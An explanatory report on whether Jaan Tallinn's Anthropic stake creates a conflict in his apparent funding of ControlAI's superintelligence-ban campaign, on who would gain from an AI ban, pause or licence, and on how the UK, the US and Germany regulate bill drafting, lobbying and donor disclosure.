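It is also unclear whether Anthropic would have grown as quickly without Tallinn. He accepted that having trusted investors may have helped the company recruit at first, though he was unsure. Venture capitalists could have matched his money but probably not his reputation as a trusted investor. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also worries about AI, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans and thought owning a share might bias him in its favour.

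By December 2026 Tallinn was more alarmed. He told the BBC he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). He wanted a moratorium on training, during which companies could keep using current models, because AI is now helping to build more AI. "That process needs to stop," he said. Although he holds shares in Anthropic, he also described the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of its most advanced models as a step in the right direction. That view fits the cap on training he had proposed in 2023.

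### The argument that Anthropic is buying rules

Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, had used the term for the AI legislation Amodei proposed in November. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, explained the logic in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026): "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." He was talking about AI companies, not ControlAI.

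Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extended the argument to groups that warn about AI, reporting that Anthropic's allies back them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a similar accusation by political funding groups with money from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump. These funding groups say the AI safety community promotes regulation that will favour Anthropic. Their backers compete with Anthropic or oppose regulation, which gives them an interest in making the accusation but doesn't make it false.

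Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has argued that a few rich donors built up the movement that warns of extinction. Germany's liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation likewise says the debate about existential risk "did not arise organically", pointing to hundreds of millions of dollars from billionaires including Tallinn and Moskovitz. This complaint differs from Sacks's, because whether donors have made a fear more prominent than it deserves is a separate question from whether they profit from it.

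To apply the capture argument to ControlAI, a critic needs to show that Tallinn gains when Anthropic does, that his money gives him influence over ControlAI, and that the rules ControlAI wants would help Anthropic. Tallinn's stake in Anthropic shows that he gains. His influence over ControlAI is unknown because the size of his support is unknown. The effect of the rules is easier to examine because ControlAI has published a draft bill.

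### Who would gain from a ban, a pause or a licence

| Policy | Likely effect on Anthropic | Who else might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ban like the US bill | Cannot build much more capable models, and may have to withdraw existing ones | Makers of specialised AI, and developers abroad |
| Ban like the UK draft, if other countries copied it | Keeps existing models, but future ones face a permanent limit | Rivals that are behind and could catch up |
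| Pause, with existing models still in use | Keeps its current sales and saves on training, but loses growth | Other companies that already have strong models |
| Licensing | Higher costs and some delay | Large companies, if small ones cannot afford to comply |

A ban would be very bad for Anthropic. Much of its $1 trillion valuation presumably reflects the profits investors expect from better models, and a permanent limit would remove many of those profits. Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI and outlaw systems with precursor traits, which could affect the models Anthropic already sells. If Tallinn's stake is worth $18.3 billion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost him $183 million. That is comparable to his total donations to AI safety, which Longterm Wiki puts at more than $150 million.

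ControlAI's UK draft would leave existing models legal, but it would be an odd way to protect a market leader. If every country adopted similar rules, companies behind Anthropic could keep improving until they reached the same limit, and Anthropic would gradually lose its advantage. The draft would also make automated AI research a serious crime, and Anthropic relies on AI for much of its research.

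The critics have a better case when it comes to a pause. If nobody may train a larger model, the companies with the best models keep their lead and no longer have to spend heavily on the next one. Tallinn's version, in which current models stay in use, would protect Anthropic's existing sales. But OpenAI and Google would benefit in the same way, and foreign developers could overtake all three if their governments did not join the pause. A long pause would also hurt a company whose investors expect rapid growth.

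A pause's effect on Anthropic would also depend on the training threshold. According to Dina, one of Anthropic's co-founders said that most of the company's 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. A pause that began at 10^26 would let Anthropic keep training such models while restraining any rival that relied on larger runs. The Sanders–Casar bill sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25, which is much less convenient for Anthropic.

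Licensing is the policy most likely to help large companies, for the same reason as the charters in the US bill, but the effect depends on who needs a licence. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an American draft with a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million. If the draft covers only companies that meet both thresholds, small rivals would be exempt, which would weaken the objection that licensing favours large companies. The draft may still benefit large developers by overriding some state rules.

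The draft linked to Anthropic is much milder than what ControlAI wants. It would let courts halt a model for 45 days, whereas ControlAI's UK draft would let a minister suspend work with no time limit and would make building superintelligence punishable by up to life in prison. Anthropic also has a more direct way to seek the rules it prefers. Earle reported that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. That is roughly 30 times the £1 million ControlAI was trying to raise.

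In a subtler version of the capture argument, ControlAI helps Anthropic without getting its ban. Lawmakers who hear a demand for prison sentences may find mandatory testing moderate by comparison, and Anthropic would be happy to accept that compromise. This could happen whatever ControlAI intended and whoever paid for it. But a campaign that persuades voters that AI companies might kill everyone could also make it harder for politicians to settle for testing. Even Casar's fallback after the midterms was a ban on recursive self-improvement.

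ControlAI's campaign statement gives this argument some support, because a licensing law would satisfy its call for binding regulation. The government could pass a law that Anthropic liked and truthfully claim to have done what more than 125 lawmakers asked for, even though ControlAI would have failed in its own aims.

### How ControlAI treats Anthropic

ControlAI's leaders do not treat Anthropic as an ally. Miotti published a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI". He also lists Anthropic's and OpenAI's political spending as part of the corporate lobbying that ControlAI has to overcome. Amodei opposes a general pause in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, so he and ControlAI disagree about the central policy as well as the tone.

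The text of the draft bill is better evidence than public criticism, which a group secretly serving a company might use as cover. Anthropic distinguishes itself from its rivals mainly by claiming to take more care over safety, so a law written for its benefit would probably reward companies with good safety policies. Under ControlAI's draft, however, a developer charged with intentionally building superintelligence could not use a voluntary safety code as a defence. None of the draft's main provisions appears to favour Anthropic over its competitors.

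Miotti does not rule out superintelligence for ever. He says it is unclear to ControlAI whether the work after a global ban should include finding ways to build superintelligence safely, under adequate institutions. A trusted company might one day benefit from this. But the draft provides no way to obtain permission, and funding a worldwide ban in the hope of a later exemption would be a strange investment.

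Anthropic's relations with the wider safety movement have also worsened. Nolan reported an "acrimonious split" between them. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) covered a statement against Anthropic, published before the company's listing. The signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners. Not all the signatories are worried about extinction. One, Beff Jezos, is a leading figure in a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Still, the split makes it harder to assume that money from Anthropic's early investors goes to groups that will support the company.

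### Conflict, disclosure and influence

If Tallinn funds ControlAI, as he probably does, he has a conflict of interest even if he never acts on it, because he is paying for a campaign about rules that affect the value of his Anthropic shares. His financial interest would favour weak rules or rules that Anthropic can easily live with, so the most natural worry is that his funding might make ControlAI go easier on the company. ControlAI's demand to ban Anthropic's future products does not look like leniency. Tallinn may also see his interests differently from most shareholders, because someone who expects extinction within a few years has little reason to value a higher share price.

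His BBC interview only partly supports this reading. A moratorium would probably cost him a fortune, but governments are unlikely to agree to one now, so he risks very little money by calling for it. Selling his shares or pledging them to charity before any such rule passed would be stronger evidence.

Tallinn's links to Anthropic and ControlAI were only partly disclosed. His investment in Anthropic has been public since 2021, and he has discussed it with critics. His support for ControlAI became widely known through Wired on 9 September 2026, the day after Sobel presented the bill. By then more than 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement. Many of them may not have known that someone with a large stake in Anthropic was backing the group, if he was already backing it when they signed. Whatever the law requires, ControlAI could answer most questions about its funding by publishing its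 larger donations with names, dates and amounts.

There is no sign that Tallinn's money changed what ControlAI asks for. Its leaders were publicly warning about extinction by 2023, and its present demands follow from those warnings, though the need for money did help shape its early short campaigns. A donor can also choose a group that already agrees with him, and Tallinn wanted limits on training before ControlAI had drafted any bill. His money has probably helped the group grow and campaign more without changing its message. If he does provide most of its budget, the real test of his influence would be a case where ControlAI wanted to campaign for something he opposed.

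## How outside groups write bills, and what they must disclose

Campaign groups and companies draft a lot of legislation in both Britain and the United States, so ControlAI did nothing unusual in writing a bill for Sobel. Neither Parliament nor Congress requires a bill's sponsor to name the people who wrote it or advised on it, and the disclosure rules in lobbying and donation laws have large gaps.

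### Who else writes bills

Friends of the Earth did much the same in 2005, when it drafted a climate bill for its Big Ask campaign and three MPs from different parties presented it to the Commons. That bill never became law, but the government agreed to legislate after more than 400 MPs backed the campaign. Bryony Worthington, who had campaigned for Friends of the Earth, joined the civil service team that wrote the government's bill. The Climate Change Act 2008 kept the campaign's main idea, a legal duty to cut emissions, but replaced the annual targets with five-year carbon budgets.

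ControlAI would presumably be happy with a similar outcome, but it has a harder task because Burnham's government rejects the ban itself. In 2006, by contrast, ministers already wanted to cut emissions and had to accept a stricter way of doing it.

In the US, interest groups often write "model bills", ready-made texts that legislators in many states can introduce. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared nearly a million state and federal bills with known models. They found more than 10,000 bills introduced over eight years that copied a model almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of these became law. The count excludes bills that borrowed a group's idea but reworded it. Some bills had misleading titles. For example, the Asbestos Transparency Act, which business groups promoted, made it harder for people with asbestos-related diseases to get compensation.

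ControlAI may be moving towards this approach. According to Pinsent Masons, it says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. But it published its UK draft online under its own name, so anyone can compare a new bill with it.

California is more open about outside help. There, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and an outside group that proposes or champions it is called its sponsor. Committee analyses normally name the sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models. The Action Fund is the political arm of the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, which ControlAI shows to MPs. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, and its author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted several of them. The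 legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that relies mainly on transparency.

SB 1047 also raised a question about money like the one about Tallinn. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Critics said Gray Swan could profit from a law requiring audits, and Hendrycks gave up his stake. The critics could raise this while legislators were still debating the bill because its sponsors were publicly known.

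AI companies try to shape legislation too. In 2025 several of them wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and Republicans added a ten-year block on such laws to a budget bill. The Senate removed the block by 99 votes to 1 that July. There is no public evidence that a company wrote the clause, so its origin is about as unclear as ControlAI's part in the Sanders–Casar bill. The industry kept pushing for federal rules in place of state ones, and by October it had a new group, Build American AI, to run advertisements for them, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported.

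The companies had more success in New York. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI, and technology firms lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to weaken it. She signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Lobbying was probably not the only reason for the changes, since Hochul also wanted the two states' rules to match.

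### What British rules require

Britain's official lobbying register covers only consultants, so ControlAI does not appear to have broken any British rule by staying off it. Under a 2014 law, people who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients must register. ControlAI's advisers lobby for their own employer, so they do not have to. Most of what ControlAI does is lobby backbench MPs and peers, and nobody has to register for that.

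The register therefore misses nearly all lobbyists. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) says consultants make up 4% of lobbyists, a figure it takes from Transparency International UK. In *We know how to fix Westminster sleaze. Why is my government waiting?* (Geoghegan, 2026), the Labour MP Phil Brickell attributes a slightly different claim to the same organisation, that at most 4% of the organisations that ministers recorded meeting are on the register. Brickell's version is more precise, because nobody has a full count of lobbyists.

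Government departments publish lists of their ministers' meetings with outside groups, but special advisers, the political staff who work for ministers, have to declare only their meetings with media executives. ControlAI says it presented its draft bill to No. 10. If it gave the draft to a special adviser, the government did not have to disclose that.

These rules may change. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ethics and Integrity Commission and Lobbying* (2026), the government asked the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a new standards watchdog, to review them in March 2026, and the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds promised a formal response. The commission reported on 9 July. According to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office “should explore sanctions” for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (2026), the commission aimed to make it easier to see who is trying to influence ministers and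 senior officials.

Under the proposals, in-house lobbyists, including those at non-profits, would have to register and say how their organisation is funded. The duty would also cover lobbying special advisers and officials below the top rank. The commission suggested raising the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000.

ControlAI would almost certainly have to register under this system because it has lobbied No. 10, but a group that briefed only backbenchers and peers might not. Spotlight on Corruption wants Parliament to consider how to record lobbying of its members, especially opposition leaders and frontbenchers, though even such a record might miss much of ControlAI's work.

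Brickell complained that the government had still not replied by 24 November, the day before the Commons was due to debate the subject. Baroness Hayter, a Labour peer, had already introduced her own bill to extend the 2014 law to in-house lobbyists, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill [HL] 2026-27* (2026). Like Sobel's, it is a private member's bill and will struggle to pass without government support.

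MPs have a separate duty to register gifts, donations and outside earnings above set values, and they may not take payment for promoting someone's cause in Parliament. No report suggests that ControlAI paid Sobel or gave him anything else he had to register. Free help with a bill is harder to classify. If a company lent an MP a researcher for months, the MP would have to register it, but campaign groups routinely send MPs suggested amendments and speeches, which MPs do not usually treat as gifts. ControlAI's finished bill of 42 clauses is worth more than a briefing note, but the group wrote it for any MP willing to take it up.

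Company accounts are the remaining British record. ControlAI's *Privacy Policy* gives its registered name as Secure Future Research Ltd, so a search for "ControlAI" might miss them. The company must file accounts every year, but a small company can leave out its income and spending and publish little more than what it owns and owes. Registered charities must publish more, but a body whose main purpose is to change the law cannot be a charity in England and Wales.

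### What American rules require

American lobbying law covers in-house staff as well as consultants. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organisation must register if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying and employs at least one lobbyist, defined as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. A lobbying firm must register a client who pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. Both thresholds rose slightly to these amounts in January 2025.

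ControlAI was paying American lobbyists well before it had its own team in Washington. It paid a Virginia firm, Chamber Hill Strategies, $20,000 for the first three months of 2024, according to a report published by the U.S. Senate (2024). The firm listed three lobbyists, two of them former congressional staff, and said they had contacted both the House and the Senate. The four bills it gave as examples, one still a draft, were all about deepfakes or AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, which fits ControlAI's early deepfakes campaign. Nothing in the report shows that the firm lobbied for a ban on superintelligence, though it also mentions AI policy and national security in general terms.

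The American arm, Control AI US, Inc., has been registered to lobby on its own behalf since 1 July 2025, around when ControlAI says its briefings in Congress began. Secure Future Research registered as a lobbyist for Control AI US from the same date, with Miotti as the contact, so the link between the two companies is public. In March 2026, another lobbyist at Control AI US's street address registered to represent it.

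Lobbying reports are much less informative about who wrote a bill. A registrant must list its lobbyists and the subjects and bills it lobbied on, give a rounded dollar figure, and state whether it contacted the House, the Senate or a federal agency. It does not have to name the members or staff it spoke to, or attach the wording it proposed. The reports for July to September 2026 were due on 20 October and would cover the weeks before Sanders and Casar published their bill, but they could show only that ControlAI had lobbied on it.

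Outside groups do not have to report some kinds of help. If a congressional office asks for specific information, a written reply does not count as a lobbying contact. Sanders's staff could therefore have asked ControlAI how its UK draft defined a precursor, for example, and ControlAI would not have had to report its written answer. The law also does not cover appeals to the public. ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages asking their elected officials to support a prohibition.

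Sponsors often name the groups that endorse a bill because it helps them win votes. ControlAI was one of several groups that publicly supported the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That bill, from a Democrat and a Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system. Congress has no rule like California's practice on sponsors, so if Sanders and Casar did consult ControlAI, they did not have to disclose it.

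### Donors and the German register

If Control AI US is a 501(c)(4), as Longterm Wiki lists it, it can keep its donors' names private. It must still file a public tax return that lists its total income, spending and directors. Since 2020, such groups have not had to name their donors to the IRS, though they must keep a record of them.

The most useful information about ControlAI's funding comes from Germany, where groups that lobby parliament must name large donors. ControlAI's American arm registered there in January 2026. According to the Bundestag lobby register (2026), it received between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations from February to December 2025. The only donor large enough to require naming was its British counterpart, Secure Future Research, which gave an unrestricted sum in the same range. So all or nearly all of the American arm's donations in that period came from Secure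 Future Research.

The German disclosure is more specific than anything ControlAI had to publish in Britain or America, but it does not identify who originally gave the money. German law requires a group to name any donor who gives more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of its donations. Here that donor was Secure Future Research, another part of ControlAI. If Tallinn or anyone else funded Secure Future Research, their name would not appear.

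The entry also shows no spending on lobbying in Germany in 2025. The group may have begun work there in 2026, or its British staff may have been doing the work before then.

### The foreign agents law

ControlAI's British funding also raises a question about foreign influence that several American politicians have asked about other groups. In late 2024, the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department, arguing that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group with British roots, should register as a foreign agent. He said that foreign citizens ran the Centre, that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual" office, and that its staff had lobbied US policymakers. The law firm Wiley summarised the letter in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over US AI Policy*.

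The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers anyone who tries to influence American policy at the direction or request of a foreign principal, which can be a government, company or non-profit. Foreign agents must publish far more than ordinary lobbyists, including detailed accounts and copies of the material they distribute.

On the public evidence, Control AI US might meet that definition, because its British counterpart provided most of its donations in 2025 and Miotti runs the whole group. But the law exempts people who represent a foreign company or non-profit if they register as lobbyists instead, as Control AI US has done. The exemption does not cover work for a foreign government or political party, but there is no sign that either is behind ControlAI. So Control AI US probably does not have to register as a foreign agent for its lobbying in Congress.

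Cruz's description also fits ControlAI less well than it does a shell company, since Leahy runs its American work from Washington.

A broader complaint is that foreign donors should not pay for American advocacy, even when the law allows it. Sutherland (2026) argued this before a House committee in *Caitlin Sutherland Testimony 2.10.26 Hearing*, mainly about climate groups. One of her examples was $49 million that the Windward Fund, an American charity, received from a foundation funded by a London hedge fund. Foreign citizens may not give money to American election campaigns, but they may fund groups that campaign on issues. Under those rules ControlAI's transfer was lawful, and it was hundreds of times smaller than the grant to the Windward Fund.

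### How much the AI industry spends

ControlAI is a small group among the many that lobby on AI. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, though many of them also worked on other issues. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020. Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying across all subjects in the second quarter of 2026.

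Election spending is larger still. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, had raised more than $125 million by January 2026, according to CNBC figures cited by Miotti. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. Public First Action, on the other side, had more than $50 million in April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anthropic was then its only publicly named donor. One of the group's leaders said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also given money, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. According to the same article, Anthropic's first $20 million could be used only for public education.

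| Group | Reported sum | Must it name its donors in the US? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $125 million raised by January 2026 | Yes |
| Public First Action | More than $50 million in hand in April 2026 | No |
| Build American AI | $500,000–600,000 on advertisements to recruit supporters | No |
| Control AI US | €110,001–120,000 in donations, February to December 2025 | No |

The sums measure different things, so they allow only a rough comparison. ControlAI's figure leaves out anything its British company spent directly on American work. Even so, all of ControlAI probably costs about £1 million a year to run, around a hundredth of what Leading the Future had raised.

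The industry also pays for public support. Build American AI claimed at least 500,000 supporters, and Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had recruited them mainly through advertisements asking people to help "beat China". ControlAI also recruits supporters and gives them tools for writing to lawmakers, so the number of messages doesn't necessarily show how many people became concerned on their own. In both cases, it would help to know who paid for the recruitment.

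### Does it matter who wrote a bill?

Bolt's complaint that Sanders did not at first disclose the consultation has a reasonable argument behind it. Most voters and legislators can't judge for themselves whether a 42-clause AI bill is well designed, so they rely partly on knowing who wrote it and what the writer stands to gain. Knowing this also helps them decide what to check. If a chip company had drafted ControlAI's rules on computing power, for example, MPs would want to check whether the reporting duties fell more heavily on its rivals. Legislators may also mistake similar bills for independent agreement if they don't know that the same group worked on them.

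The usual reply is that elected members are responsible for the bills they introduce. Sobel chose to adopt ControlAI's text, defended it in the Commons, and would need a majority of MPs to pass it. The words have the same legal effect whoever wrote them. Critics can object that the bill has no defence for security researchers without knowing anything about ControlAI, and supporters can add one by amendment. Members also have small staffs and need outside expertise. Brickell, who wants much stricter rules on lobbying, agrees that good policy depends on governments hearing from campaigners, charities and businesses.

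That reply works best when Parliament examines the text. Sobel's bill got a short speech and no debate, so the public vote that is supposed to make authorship unimportant may never happen. Until then, the bill's main effect is on public opinion, where its source matters more. But ControlAI did its drafting openly. The consultation on the American bill is a better example of the problem because the sponsors did not mention it. Adopting California's practice would take Congress and Parliament very little effort. A sponsor would add a line to the explanatory notes naming any outside group that supplied text.

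Donor disclosure increases transparency but reduces donors' privacy. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership list, because its members faced violence and dismissal. In 2021 the court also struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. People who give small sums to an unpopular cause still have good reason to want privacy, but someone who provides half of a group's budget has a weaker claim to it because they may be able to influence what the group asks Parliament to pass.

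Groups that worry about AI are not always more open about their funding than the companies they criticise. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that Leading the Future names all its donors, while Public First Action can keep most of its donors private. The industry's record is also mixed, because Leading the Future funds Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

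Germany's threshold is a sensible compromise, since it protects small donors and identifies those a group depends on. But ControlAI's entry shows a flaw in the rule, which would be useful here only if it also required a group funded by an affiliate to name the affiliate's large donors.
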